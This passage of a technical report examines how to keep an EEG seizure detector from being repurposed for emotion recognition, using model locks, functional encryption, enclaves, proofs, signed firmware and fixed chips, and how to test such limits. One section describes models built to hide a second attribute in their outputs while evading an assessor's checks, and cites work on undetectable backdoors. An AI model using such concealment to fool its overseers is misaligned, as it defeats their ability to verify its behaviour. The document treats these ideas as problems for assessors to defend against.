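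None of these papers tests a lock on EEG. The methods in the survey by Hong and colleagues are all for images or text, and Deng and colleagues say it is unclear whether their results apply to other kinds of data. Someone may have tried a lock on EEG since the survey came out in early 2025, but for now the case for locking a seizure detector rests on analogy with other kinds of data.

Even in the best case for which there are figures, a lock would do little to hinder emotion recognition. General pre-training raised the small NeurDuo network's score on FACED from 48.8% to 58.9%, so a perfect lock would have lowered an emotion recogniser's score by about ten points. In practice the loss would be smaller, because a developer could switch to another pre-trained network instead of starting from random weights. CBraMod, whose weights anyone can download, scored 53.7% in the same tests, so someone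 who found NeurDuo locked could fine-tune CBraMod and lose only about five points.

An opponent could also avoid the lock by training a new network to recognise emotions. Researchers share emotion datasets such as FACED, SEED and DEAP, and the network that He and colleagues trained on SEED has fewer than a million weights, compared with 54 million for the image network in SOPHON's main test. Locking a seizure detector therefore only forces an opponent to spend some time on a single graphics card, whereas locking a language model can force them to find another model that cost millions to train.

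Developers could also lock the architecture instead of the weights. ArchLock, a method that Hong and colleagues include in their survey, searches for network designs that do badly on the restricted task even with the best weights anyone can find for them. The idea is appealing for EEG because NeurDuo lost 13 points on emotion and almost nothing on seizures when its developers removed the separate representations for each electrode. Retraining can't restore an ability that the design rules out, but a person with the raw signal can choose another design, so locking the architecture has the same limit as locking the weights.

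A lock might be more useful for an unusual sensor. Suppose a manufacturer has trained its encoder on 100,000 hours of recordings from electrodes behind the ear, and no public emotion dataset uses such electrodes. The encoder has learned what chewing, sweat and a loose contact look like on that device. An employer with a few dozen labelled hours from its staff couldn't train a model to learn all that from scratch, and a public model trained on full electrode caps might not help much. The manufacturer's encoder could then give the employer a large head start, and a lock that reduced it would protect people.

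Even then, the manufacturer should measure the head start before trying to remove it. Song and Shmatikov found head starts ranging from about 15 points to slightly below zero, depending on the network and the second task. If a detector trained only on seizures gives no head start on emotion recognition, there is nothing for a lock to remove, and adding one can only make the detector worse.

If the head start is large, the lock also has to allow legitimate retraining. Seizures differ between patients, so a clinic may want to fine-tune the detector on a new patient's recordings. SOPHON's stated goals cover the network's existing task and the restricted one, but not further training for a permitted purpose. BECON's developers tested such training. After fine-tuning, their locked model classified news articles better than the unlocked one (88.5% against 84.1%) but did worse on school mathematics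 problems (16.0% against 18.2%). For a seizure detector, the corresponding test would be whether a clinic can still adapt it to a patient whose seizures begin with fear, because a lock against emotion is most likely to interfere with training on those recordings.

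## Controlling what runs: encryption, secure enclaves, firmware and fixed chips

Locking the weights does not stop someone who has the raw signal from running a different network on it. To prevent that, engineers have to control which computations anyone can perform on the signal. They can encrypt the recording so that only one chosen result comes out, or build hardware that runs only approved software.

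### A key for one function

With ordinary encryption, anyone who has the key can read the whole recording. Functional encryption can instead limit a key to computing one function of the recording. Whoever sets up the system creates a public key, which anyone can use to encrypt a recording x, and a secret master key. The holder of the master key can derive further keys from it, each for one function f. A clinic with the key for f can compute f(x) from the encrypted recording but learns nothing else about x. If f is the detector's yes-or-no decision, the clinic learns only that decision, which makes this the closest mathematical equivalent of purpose limitation.

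The guarantee has a precise form. An attacker picks two recordings, x₀ and x₁, and receives an encrypted copy of one of them, selected at random. The attacker may hold the key for any function that gives the same result on both:

f(x₀) = f(x₁)

The scheme is secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can do noticeably better than chance at telling which of the two recordings was encrypted. If a calm window and a fearful one both give "no alarm", a clinic that has only the alarm key can't tell them apart, however good its emotion classifier is.

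That protection lasts only until someone issues a key for another function. *Partially Encrypted Machine Learning using Functional Encryption* (Ryffel, Dufour-Sans and colleagues, 2019) notes that one encrypted input works with several function keys. A key for an emotion function issued in 2036 would therefore work on encrypted recordings from 2026.

Their own scheme shows why the mathematics doesn't prevent this. It handles quadratic functions, which multiply pairs of inputs and add up the products with fixed coefficients. The master key consists of two secret lists of numbers, s and t. In simplified form, encryption mixes these with the recording so that anyone can compute

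g^(q(x) − q(s, t))

for any quadratic function q. Here g belongs to a group in which it is easy to raise g to a power but hard to work out a large power from the result. The key for q is g^q(s, t). Multiplying the two cancels the secret term and leaves g^q(x), and the clinic can find q(x) from that because it is a fairly small number. Whoever knows s and t can make such a key for any quadratic function, and an emotion function takes no more work than a seizure function.

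### Digits, fonts and an intermediate layer

Ryffel and colleagues tried the scheme on 60,000 images of digits in two fonts. The permitted task was to read the digit, and the font was the private attribute.

A single quadratic function makes a weak classifier, and the scheme can't apply a second encrypted function to the result of the first, because evaluating a function also decrypts its result. So only the first part of the network ran on the encrypted image. It produced ten unencrypted numbers, which ordinary layers turned into a digit. The network read over 97.7% of the digits correctly. Encrypting the image took 12.1 seconds, and evaluation on a single computer took another 2.97.

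The ten numbers were an intermediate representation that contained information about the font as well as the digit. A new classifier trained on them identified the font 93.5% of the time, and 96.9% of the time when all the images showed the same digit, compared with 50% for guessing. The encryption had worked as designed, but the function's output still revealed the font.

Ryffel and colleagues countered this with a form of censoring. They first reduced the number of outputs. With four outputs, the font classifier's accuracy fell to 76.4%. They then also trained the network against a simulated adversary, a neural network that predicted the font. After that, ten standard classifiers, tested on images of a single digit, identified the font only 52.5% to 58.9% of the time. The most accurate were random forests and gradient boosting, which work very differently from the adversary. They describe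 hiding every attribute except the permitted one as an open problem.

An EEG version would have the same leak. The power of a signal in a frequency band is a quadratic function of the samples, so this kind of scheme could release band power at each electrode. Both a simple seizure detector and an emotion recogniser like the one He and colleagues built from band-power shares could run on those numbers. The function key should therefore release only a single seizure score. A yes-or-no alarm would reveal even less, but comparing a score with a threshold is not a quadratic operation, so the clinic would have to make that comparison after decryption.

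### Functional encryption on EEG recordings

Banerjee (2025) ran functional encryption on seizure data in *Privacy-Preserving Edge Computing from Pairing-Based Inner Product Functional Encryption*, using a scheme that computes only weighted sums. Each sample was one second of EEG, recorded as 178 numbers. On a Raspberry Pi, encrypting a sample took 291 milliseconds and decrypting the score took 1,567 milliseconds, so the board would fall behind a live signal from even one channel.

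The classifier was right about 80% of the time on a test set with equal numbers of seizure and non-seizure samples. If it made errors equally often on both, it would wrongly flag about 17,000 seconds of a seizure-free day. A weighted sum of the raw signal values can't measure band power, which probably explains some of the errors. The scheme uses the master key for encryption, so the wearable has to store it. A thief who extracted the master key could make a key for any other weighted sum.

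Functional encryption for arbitrary networks is much further off. Ryffel and colleagues note that it is essentially equivalent to indistinguishability obfuscation, a way of scrambling a program so that it still works but its inner workings stay hidden. *Diamond iO* (Suegami, Bottazzi and Park, 2025) describes a large theoretical speed-up for such obfuscation, but its June 2026 revision still calls it "far from practical". According to Zero Knowledge's podcast notes, *The First Steps Toward Practical iO?*, obfuscating a circuit with a four-bit input can take more than six hours and produce a 50-gigabyte file.

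Cryptographers are still making quadratic functional encryption more efficient, as Zalonis, Scheu-Hachtel and Armknecht (2026) do in *A New Construction Method*. The survey *SoK* (2025) warns that the overhead of functional encryption may rule it out for some uses, particularly real-time ones.

A wristband that can run the detector itself has little need for functional encryption, because it can send the alarm and delete the signal. Functional encryption would be more useful for an archive. A hospital could keep encrypted recordings for years and give a research group a key that lets it compute only a seizure score for each window. The group would not need an immediate answer, so a few seconds of computing per window might be acceptable.

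### Secure enclaves and remote attestation

A secure enclave, or trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a processor that hides a program and its data from the rest of the machine and from the company that operates the server. An enclave can run an ordinary neural network at close to normal speed, so it avoids the main drawback of functional encryption.

The wearer needs some way to know which program is in the enclave. Remote attestation provides it, and for a seizure detector it could work as follows:

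1. The server loads the seizure program into the enclave. The processor computes the program's hash, a short fingerprint that changes if any part of the program changes.
2. The enclave creates a new pair of encryption keys. The processor signs the fingerprint and the public key with a secret that traces back to the chipmaker.
3. The wearer's phone checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with an approved one.
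4. If they match, the phone encrypts the EEG with the public key. Only the enclave can decrypt it, and the program sends back only the alarm.

This proves to the phone which program will receive the EEG. It doesn't prove that the program detects only seizures, so someone has to read the source code and confirm that it produces the approved fingerprint. The wearer also has to trust the chipmaker and the physical security of the server.

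That last assumption has become harder to defend. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) reports on TEE.fail, an attack that defeated the latest enclaves from all three chipmakers. The attack takes about three minutes, but the attacker must control the operating system's core and insert a small device between a memory chip and its slot on the motherboard. An outside hacker would struggle to do both, but the company that operates the server already has access to the machine and its operating system. If it extracted the signing secret, it could run an emotion recogniser outside the enclave and still send the phone a valid attestation.

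Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, estimates that enclave attestation is two to three years from practical use, because Google and Amazon sell enclaves but don't offer them through their main AI services. A hospital that hosted its own small seizure network could already rent an enclave to run it in. A stricter version would attach a certificate to every output, tying it to the input, the weights and the enclave. Ansari estimates that this is five to ten years away.

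### Proofs that a named model produced an output

A zero-knowledge proof can show which model ran without relying on special hardware. The model's owner first publishes a commitment, which fixes the weights without revealing them. With each answer, the server sends a proof that the committed model computed it from the given input. The client can check the proof without learning anything about the weights (*zkComposer*, 2026). *NanoZK* (2026) uses a separate proof for each layer, so that many machines can share the work. In its scheme, the client also checks the commitment against the model that the provider announced.

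Producing a proof takes far more computing than running the model. *zkComposer* measured an existing system, zkGPT, on a machine with 192 processor cores. zkGPT needed 147.7 seconds to prove a 64-token response that took 0.095 seconds to generate, about 1,560 times as long. Using more than 16 processor threads did not make it faster. Checking a proof is much faster than producing one. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026), a system called zkLLM took 388.3 seconds to produce a proof for a language model with seven billion weights, and 2.36 seconds to check it.

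The same paper describes a much faster method, which commits to the whole computation in 5.8 milliseconds and lets the client check it in 12.4 milliseconds. But the client checks only the values along a path through the network, and the proof contains those values and the weights that connect them. For a seizure detector, the proof would reveal some of the internal features that the manufacturer should keep on the device.

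*ZKTorch* (Chen, Tang and Kang, 2025) explains that general-purpose provers are very slow, while faster ones designed for one kind of network are hard to update. Ansari estimates that proofs for large commercial models are five to ten years away. The language model in the zkLLM test has about 1,500 times as many weights as the smallest NeurDuo encoder, so proofs for seizure detectors could be practical sooner.

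The main problem is that a proof covers only the model that produced the output, and reducing the computation that proofs require would not solve this. A server with the wearer's EEG could run the seizure network, produce a valid proof that it did so, and then run an emotion recogniser on the same recording without anyone knowing.

Proofs would help more if the device produced them and the clinic checked them. A zero-knowledge proof can hide the input, so the device could prove that an alarm came from the approved network without sending the EEG. With two alarms a day, it would need to produce only two proofs, perhaps on the wearer's phone. The clinic would still have to trust that the input came from a real sensor, and the proof would not show whether the approved network's output contains a hidden second message.

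### Access only through a service

The simplest way to stop outsiders from fine-tuning a seizure network is hosted access, in which hospitals send EEG to the manufacturer's server and receive alarms. Ansari rates this kind of access control as available now. Amazon, Anthropic, Google and OpenAI restrict their AI services to authorised accounts and can limit or withdraw access. But the hospital gets no proof of what happens on the server, so it relies on the manufacturer's word.

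If a seizure detector runs on the company's servers, nobody outside the company can retrain the network, but the company receives every patient's raw signal and can run any network on it. A secure enclave could reduce that risk but would not remove it. The detector would also stop working whenever the connection failed, which is dangerous for someone who has seizures at night.

Ansari found that the controls in his survey work when the provider cooperates and the users have low or medium technical ability. He rated none of them adequate against a provider with the resources of a state.

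### Secure boot, signed firmware and encrypted weights

Running the whole detector on the wearable keeps the raw signal away from servers. The wearer's privacy then depends on which software the wearable will run.

Manufacturers use secure boot to control which software a device runs. Permanent code in the processor contains a fingerprint of the manufacturer's public key. When the device starts, this code checks the signature on the next piece of software, which checks the one after it, and so on up to the main firmware and the network's weights. The device won't run anything that fails the check. A version counter can also stop an attacker from reinstalling an old, properly signed version with a known flaw. These checks use almost no battery power, because most of the work happens at start-up or during an update.

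The manufacturer can also encrypt the weights in storage and keep the decryption key in a protected part of the processor. A thief who copied the memory of a lost wristband could then not use or fine-tune the weights. Locks with a secret key also need this kind of hardware.

A device can use a signature to check that the manufacturer approved its software. The wearer cannot confirm this unless the device also supports attestation, and the signature does not show what the software is for. Secure boot would stop an employer from loading an emotion recogniser onto a worker's wristband, but it would allow one signed by the manufacturer. Secure boot also checks software only as it loads, so an attacker could still take control of a running device by exploiting a flaw in approved firmware.

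### Chips with fixed or reloadable weights

A chip with the seizure network built permanently into its circuits would give stronger protection, because even a correctly signed update could not change it. A detector can run locally on very little power. *Real-time Sub-milliwatt Epilepsy Detection Implemented on a Spiking Neural Network* (2024) describes a chip that detects seizures using less than a thousandth of a watt. On one CHB-MIT recording, the chip raised the alarm 1.5 seconds after the marked start of the seizure.

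Research chips are often reprogrammable, though. *Epileptic Seizure Detection on an Ultra-Low-Power Embedded RISC-V Processor* describes a network that runs as software on a general-purpose processor. The seizure-prediction chip in *Precise and low-power closed-loop neuromodulation through algorithm-integrated circuit co-design* loads its instructions and data from outside. *CMOS Point-of-Care Diagnostics Technologies*, a review, lists versatility among the design aims of a 256-channel chip that classifies brain activity. Versatility is a sensible aim for a research chip, but purpose limitation requires a chip restricted to its intended use.

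Engineers could make a fixed chip by building the model's weights into the wiring or storing them in memory that can be written only once. Simple algorithms would suit this best. *Real-Time Multi-Channel Epileptic Seizure Detection Exploiting an Ultra-Low-Complexity Algorithm–Hardware Co-Design Approach* describes a very simple detection method designed together with the hardware that runs it. The chip would need to fix the head as well as the encoder, because otherwise someone could load a new head that recognises emotion from the encoder's representation.

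The chip's connections matter as much as its weights. Wearables usually have a second processor that controls the radio. If that processor can read the sensor, it can send the raw signal to a phone, and the fixed chip no longer limits how the signal is used. The sensor should connect only to the detector chip, which should connect to the radio by a single wire that carries the alarm.

A fixed chip can't adapt to a new patient or learn to ignore toothbrushing. The designer could leave the alarm threshold adjustable but limit its range in the circuit so that nobody could lower it far enough to expose small changes in the score. Any other change would require a new chip, which for an implant could mean surgery.

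### Who can authorise a new purpose

Apart from the fixed chip, all the controls that restrict what runs have someone who can change the rules.

| Control | What it takes to add emotion recognition | Who usually has it |
|---|---|---|
| Functional encryption | The master key | A key authority, or the device itself in Banerjee's scheme |
| Secure enclave | Control over which fingerprints the phone accepts | The app's developer |
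| Hosted access | Control of the server | The provider |
| Secure boot | The key that signs firmware | The manufacturer |
| Fixed chip | A replacement chip | Whoever supplies the next device |

For most commercial detectors, the manufacturer would probably fill nearly all of these roles. It might keep its promise for years and then go bankrupt, and whoever bought its assets would get the keys along with the patents. A court or government could also order it to sign something, and a thief could steal the signing key.

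Cryptographers have tried to make the key authority less powerful. Nuoskala, Abdinasibfar and colleagues (2026), in *Homomorphic Functional Encryption*, call it a central point of trust and an attractive target. In their design, the authority works on an encrypted copy of the master key and never sees the key itself, which makes theft harder. But the design also keeps the authority from learning which function each new key is for. This protects trade secrets but weakens purpose limitation, because the authority can't refuse to issue a key for recognising emotions if it can't see what the key is for.

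A simpler option is for the device to accept a new detector only if both the manufacturer and an independent body, such as a patients' organisation, have signed it. The two could still agree to add emotion recognition, but the manufacturer could no longer do it alone and in secret.

### A seizure monitor that gained a second use

Some new purposes are welcome. Hospitals use a headband and pocket-sized EEG recorder from the American company Ceribell to detect seizures. In December 2025, the FDA cleared new Ceribell software that uses the same hardware to detect signs of delirium, a state of acute confusion common in intensive care. The recorder still sends the EEG to a cloud server over Wi-Fi and gets the result back. The software gives its first assessment after 30 minutes and a new one every 15 minutes after that.

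This kind of extension can help patients. Ceribell (2025) says that delirium affects about 31% of patients in intensive care and often goes unrecognised. The company now calls its system a "platform" that can monitor for seizures and delirium at the same time. A recorder wired permanently to a seizure-only chip could not have added delirium monitoring, so hospitals would have needed another device.

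The case also shows how broadly a regulator may define a purpose. Ceribell compared its software with an existing monitor for acute encephalopathy, a disturbance of brain function. It argued that detecting a different condition was not a new intended use, because both products use EEG to help assess a neuropsychiatric condition. The FDA found the two products substantially equivalent. A product that used EEG to help assess depression might fit the same description, although it would need its own clinical evidence.

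The FDA reviewed the software's safety and effectiveness, and noted in its letter that clearance does not mean the product complies with other laws. In Europe, the GDPR separately governs whether a hospital may use a patient's EEG for a second purpose.

### Updating a detector safely

Freezing a device completely would keep it to its intended purpose, but its faults would also become permanent. US law makes a complete freeze difficult for connected devices. Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act requires manufacturers of devices that contain software and can connect to the internet to plan for security flaws and provide patches, as soon as possible when the flaws are critical.

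Regulators also allow some planned changes without a new review. In its letter to Ceribell, the FDA approved a "predetermined change control plan", in which the manufacturer sets out changes in advance. Changes that follow the plan need no new application, but a major change in intended use outside the plan does. The FDA approved another such plan for Ceribell's seizure-detection software for infants. Similarly, under the EU's AI Act, changes that the provider specified at the first assessment do not count as substantial modifications. These plans limit what a manufacturer may lawfully release, but the device will still run anything with a valid signature.

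Engineers could avoid much of the conflict by separating the parts that need different kinds of update. Many security patches fix the software that communicates with the outside world. If that software runs on the radio processor and receives only alarms, the manufacturer can patch it without changing the detector. An attacker who took over the radio could suppress or fake alarms, which would be dangerous, but could not get the EEG.

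Updates to the detector itself are harder to control, because patients benefit when it improves. The device could accept new weights only if they fit the existing network design and carry both signatures, while radio patches would need only the manufacturer's signature. But the same design might recognise emotions with different weights, so the second signer would have to test each new version and not just read its description. If testing took three months, patients' existing detectors would miss seizures during that time that the new version would have caught.

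## Testing whether the limit holds

Anyone who approves new versions of a detector needs a test with a clear pass mark. Researchers usually test for an ability and, if they don't find it, report only that they didn't find it. A manufacturer that promises its detector cannot recognise emotions needs evidence that any such ability is smaller than a limit set before the test began.

### Setting the margin in advance

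Suppose the assessor and the manufacturer agree that a probe may beat guessing by up to three percentage points. The claim passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the probe's advantage lies below three points, and it fails if the whole interval lies above. If the interval includes three points, the test was too small to decide. Medical researchers use similar reasoning to show that a new drug is no worse than an existing one.

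When features leave the device every few seconds, the margin should apply to a whole day of data, because small advantages add up over many windows.

The width of the interval depends mainly on the number of people, because windows from the same person resemble each other. If accuracy varies between people with a standard deviation of eight points, a test on 23 people gives an interval of plus or minus about 3.5 points. Narrowing it to plus or minus one point takes about 250 people.

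*A Negative-Control Protocol for Clinical EEG Foundation-Model Benchmarks* (Zare, 2026) shows that a small test can be inconclusive. On the 23 patients in CHB-MIT, a foundation model called REVE scored 5.4 points higher than a conventional classifier on the ROC measure for seizure detection, but the interval ran from −0.4 to 11.2. An assessor using a three-point margin could not have said whether the difference was acceptable, because the interval included values on both sides of that margin.

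### Choosing people, emotions and signals

The assessor should test on people and emotional events that were absent from the training data. Xu and Plataniotis (2026), in *How Much of Cross-Subject EEG Emotion Recognition Is Stimulus Memorization?*, tested three published emotion recognisers when only the people were new. Each had to distinguish positive from negative clips in FACED, where guessing scores 50%. They repeated the test after shuffling the training labels, which removes any real information about emotion.

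| Recogniser | Familiar clips | New clips | New clips, shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLISA | 71.7% | 60.2% | 61.7% |
| MSHCL | 76.4% | 74.0% | 58.4% |
| DAEST | 81.8% | 61.0% | 60.1% |

On new clips, CLISA and DAEST did about as well with shuffled labels as with real ones. The scores with shuffled labels are above 50% because each method uses the test data to select its best round of training. An assessor should therefore choose between probes using data from one group of people and report the chosen probe's result on another group.

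Holding back part of each clip for testing is not enough. *Beyond Reconstruction* (2025) trained a network on the earlier part of the SEED recordings and tested it on a later part. In 60.0% of cases, the network correctly identified which of 15 clips was playing, compared with 6.7% for guessing. *EEG based Emotion Recognition* (2022) warns against an even weaker test, in which researchers randomly divide segments of the same recording between training and testing.

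Film clips should be only one source of emotion. Volunteers could also recall events, have difficult conversations and answer short mood surveys during a working day. The assessor should test every signal the device records, such as EEG, skin conductance, heart rate and movement, separately and together.

The calm and emotional recordings must come from the same people wearing the device under assessment. Zare found that a simple classifier, given features from any of five foundation models, could tell perfectly which of two datasets a recording came from. If all the calm recordings came from one dataset and all the fearful ones from another, a probe could score 100% by identifying the dataset, without detecting fear.

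Testing on new people shows how well a general emotion recogniser would work. An employer could also train a model on one worker, so the assessor should also train a model on each volunteer's data from the first few weeks and test it on new events from later weeks.

### A procedure for each meaning of "cannot"

If the manufacturer claims only that the product does not report emotion, the assessor records everything the product sends over several weeks, including battery reports and the exact times of messages. Volunteers with epilepsy log their moods over the same period. The assessor then trains classifiers to predict those moods from the records, hour by hour and day by day. For a fair comparison, the assessor uses a classifier trained only on the time of day and when seizures occurred, because the product has to reveal seizures anyway.

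One successful probe is enough to refute a claim about internal features, so the assessor needs to run probes of increasing strength on every layer that an outsider could see. The assessor can start with a linear probe, then try decision trees and small neural networks, and finally a large network that reads long sequences of windows. If the manufacturer censored the features, the assessor should also try to undo the censoring with a converter like Song and Shmatikov's.

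Running the same probes on an untrained copy of the network shows how much the training contributed. In Zare's seizure tests on CHB-MIT, a probe scored 0.793 on REVE's features and 0.691 on those of untrained copies. Guessing scores 0.5, so the untrained layers preserved enough of the signal to give about two thirds of REVE's advantage over guessing.

To test the weights, the assessor fine-tunes the detector on emotion recordings and compares it with a network trained from scratch. The assessor can follow the method of Chen and colleagues, who fine-tuned ten EEG foundation models and trained the same architectures from random weights, using 2%, 5%, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of the labelled training data. The pretrained models' average advantage grew from 0.4 points with 2% of the data to 8.2 points with all of it, so an assessor who tried only the smallest amount would have missed nearly all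 of the benefit.

For a seizure detector, the from-scratch baseline should also include the best known emotion architecture. Both routes should get the same data, computing time and number of attempts to tune the training settings.

To check whether the manufacturer can replace the network, the assessor traces the sensor's connections on the circuit board and finds out who holds each signing key, because experiments on the network itself cannot show this. The assessor then tries to install unsigned software, an outdated signed version and an emotion recogniser that lacks one of the required signatures. The device should reject all three.

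### A worked example with invented figures

Suppose a manufacturer claims that its EEG headband's features do not reveal emotion and that starting from its weights makes it no easier to train an emotion classifier. The assessor tests whether a classifier can tell fearful from calm windows in new people, using new sources of fear and recordings without seizures. The agreed margin is three points for each claim, and every confidence interval extends 1.5 points either side of the estimate. The figures below are invented.

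| Chance | Best probe | Fine-tuned | From scratch | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51% | 62% | 62% | Both claims pass |
| 50% | 51% | 70% | 62% | Features pass, weights fail |
| 50% | 60% | 62% | 62% | Features fail, weights pass |
| 50% | 60% | 70% | 62% | Both claims fail |
| 50% | 52% | 64% | 62% | Undecided, more people needed |
| 50% | 51% | 53% | 62% | Features pass, weights need longer retraining before a verdict |
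| 50% | 50% | 51% | 51% | No verdict, because the test may contain too little fear |

A fine-tuned score of 53%, well below the from-scratch baseline, suggests that the manufacturer has locked the weights. The assessor should keep retraining, because SOPHON's locked network eventually overtook one trained from scratch.

If even a new network scores only 51%, the headband may not record signs of fear, or the volunteers may not have been afraid. The assessor can distinguish these explanations by having the volunteers wear a full electrode cap at the same time. If a network can detect fear from the cap's signal but not from the headband's, that is good evidence that the headband's sensor does not record signs of fear.

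Results in which a model trained from scratch scores 62% do not support a claim about the whole device, because anyone with the raw signal can reach that score without the manufacturer's weights.

### Why a pass is weak evidence

The confidence interval accounts for the chance that testing other people would have given a different result, but not for the chance that a more capable attacker would have done so.

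Song and Shmatikov found this problem in earlier work on adversarial censoring. In 2017, Xie and colleagues had tested censored representations with logistic regression, a linear classifier weaker than the network they had trained the encoder to defeat. Song and Shmatikov used a probe as strong as that network and recovered much more of the censored information. On health records, for instance, censoring barely reduced the leak of patients' ages.

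Linear probes can underestimate EEG networks too. In *OmniEEG-Bench* (2026), only five foundation models ranked above EEGConformer, a task-specific network, when their encoders stayed frozen, but most foundation models did after full fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues likewise found that most EEG foundation models needed full fine-tuning to work well on a new task. A failed probe is therefore weak evidence of what someone with the weights could do.

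Tests of locks have the same weakness. Ding and colleagues assumed the attacker had only a small amount of the restricted data, such as a tenth of it. Li and colleagues warn that testing a lock only against the attacker its developer simulated can give "a false sense of security".

A passing result can also go out of date. When Chen and colleagues increased one model's pre-training data from 600 to 30,000 hours, its average score after fine-tuning rose by 4.2 points on new people and by 6.7 points on people it had already trained on. Someone who stores a wearer's features today could try again to recognise emotions from them with a better model in five years, and a software update can't protect data that has already left the device.

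An assessor can make a pass more convincing by paying several independent teams to attack the detector with methods of their own choosing, since twenty failed attempts with similar probes provide little more evidence than one. The assessor should report how much labelled data, computing time and access each team had, so that readers know what kind of attacker the result covers.

### Detectors built to pass

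Testing becomes harder if the manufacturer is trying to deceive the assessor. Malekzadeh and colleagues looked for signs that distinguish an ordinary classifier from one that hides a second attribute in its score. The most promising sign was entropy, because scores that hide a second attribute tend to be less predictable.

In one experiment, networks sorted faces into three age groups, and the dishonest ones also secretly encoded in their scores which of three racial groups the person belonged to. The scores had an average entropy of 0.48 bits for an ordinary network and 0.63 for a dishonest one. When the researchers also trained the dishonest network to keep its entropy low, the figure fell to 0.28, so an assessor who relied on entropy would have found it less suspicious than the ordinary network. The low-entropy network still revealed the racial group 81.4% of the time, and its accuracy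 on age did not suffer.

A better test is to train a classifier to detect the hidden attribute from the scores. Malekzadeh and colleagues suggest that regulators could check for hidden messages using test sets labelled with sensitive attributes. But they point out that the companies under suspicion often own the best data, and that an assessor may not know which attribute to look for. A supplier could also scramble the message with a secret key, so that the assessor's classifier could not distinguish it from random noise.

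Reading the weights can't close this gap in general. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022) and *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (2026) describe ways to hide behaviour in some kinds of model. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient method can detect this behaviour, even with a complete description of the model.

### What proof can settle

Some limits hold regardless of the attacker's skill. An assessor can establish them by counting possible outputs, inspecting the hardware or relying on a cryptographic proof, although each method works only under certain conditions.

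| Property | Evidence | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| A day of alarms carries at most a set number of bits | Counting | The device sends nothing else |
| The device does not measure skin conductance | Hardware inspection | The devices on sale match the one inspected |
| A clinic's key reveals only the seizure score | Cryptographic proof | Nobody issues the clinic another key |
| An alarm came from the approved network | Cryptographic proof | The input came from the real sensor |
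| Features reveal almost no emotion | Testing | Attackers are no stronger than the testers |
| Weights give almost no head start | Testing | Attackers are no stronger than the testers |
| Alarms reveal little about the wearer's stress | Testing in daily life | Other wearers resemble the volunteers |

Counting the possible alarm logs gives an upper bound on the information they can carry, even if the manufacturer is dishonest, but this requires a hard limit on the number of alarms. Suppose the device can start an alarm at any of the 43,200 two-second steps in a day and never sends more than two alarms a day. There are then about 933 million possible daily logs, so each log can carry at most log₂(933 million), or 29.8 bits.

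However, a device limited to two alarms would not signal a third seizure. With a limit of ten, the alarms could carry up to about 132 bits, more than enough for the 76-bit emotion log. A limit high enough to keep patients safe is therefore too high to rule out such a log.

### What regulators require today

In the EU, an independent certification organisation called a notified body assesses most seizure detectors before they go on sale. Under the Medical Device Regulation, the manufacturer must show that the detector performs as intended and that its benefits outweigh its risks. This mainly requires evidence about missed seizures and false alarms. The manufacturer must also assess the risks of reasonably foreseeable misuse.

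The AI Act's high-risk duties will add to this assessment from August 2028. The Act sets requirements for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, according to COMPAMED's *AI Medical Devices*. The European Commission's *MDCG 2025-6* (2025) answers questions on how the two laws fit together. According to OpenRegulatory's guide to it, also titled *MDCG 2025-6* (2026), manufacturers can add the AI Act's controls to their existing technical documentation and conformity assessment.

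Neither law specifically requires evidence that a seizure detector cannot recognise emotions. Article 9 of the AI Act requires tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance, much like the margin described above, but those metrics and thresholds must suit the system's intended purpose. A detector could therefore meet every threshold for seizures without anyone testing whether it can recognise emotions.

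Vague wording in the manual can widen that purpose. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026), a law firm's update, reports that under draft Commission guidelines from May 2026, a system's intended purpose will include high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not exclude them. This gives a manufacturer a good reason to write "not for emotion recognition" in the manual, but does not require it to test whether the device could recognise emotions.

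US law is similar. When the FDA clears a device because it is substantially equivalent to an existing one, it determines the intended use from the proposed labelling. If the agency thinks people are likely to use the device for something else and that this could cause harm, it can require a warning about that use in the labelling, but the provision does not require a technical limit.

A European manufacturer could still submit test results voluntarily. If its risk assessment lists emotion recognition by an employer as foreseeable misuse, it has to explain how it reduced that risk, and it could use the tests described here as evidence. A manufacturer that advertises the limit would also have a reason to gather evidence, because Article 7 of the Medical Device Regulation forbids manufacturers from misleading users by claiming properties that a device does not have. Falsely claiming that a detector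 "cannot recognise emotions" would arguably break that rule.
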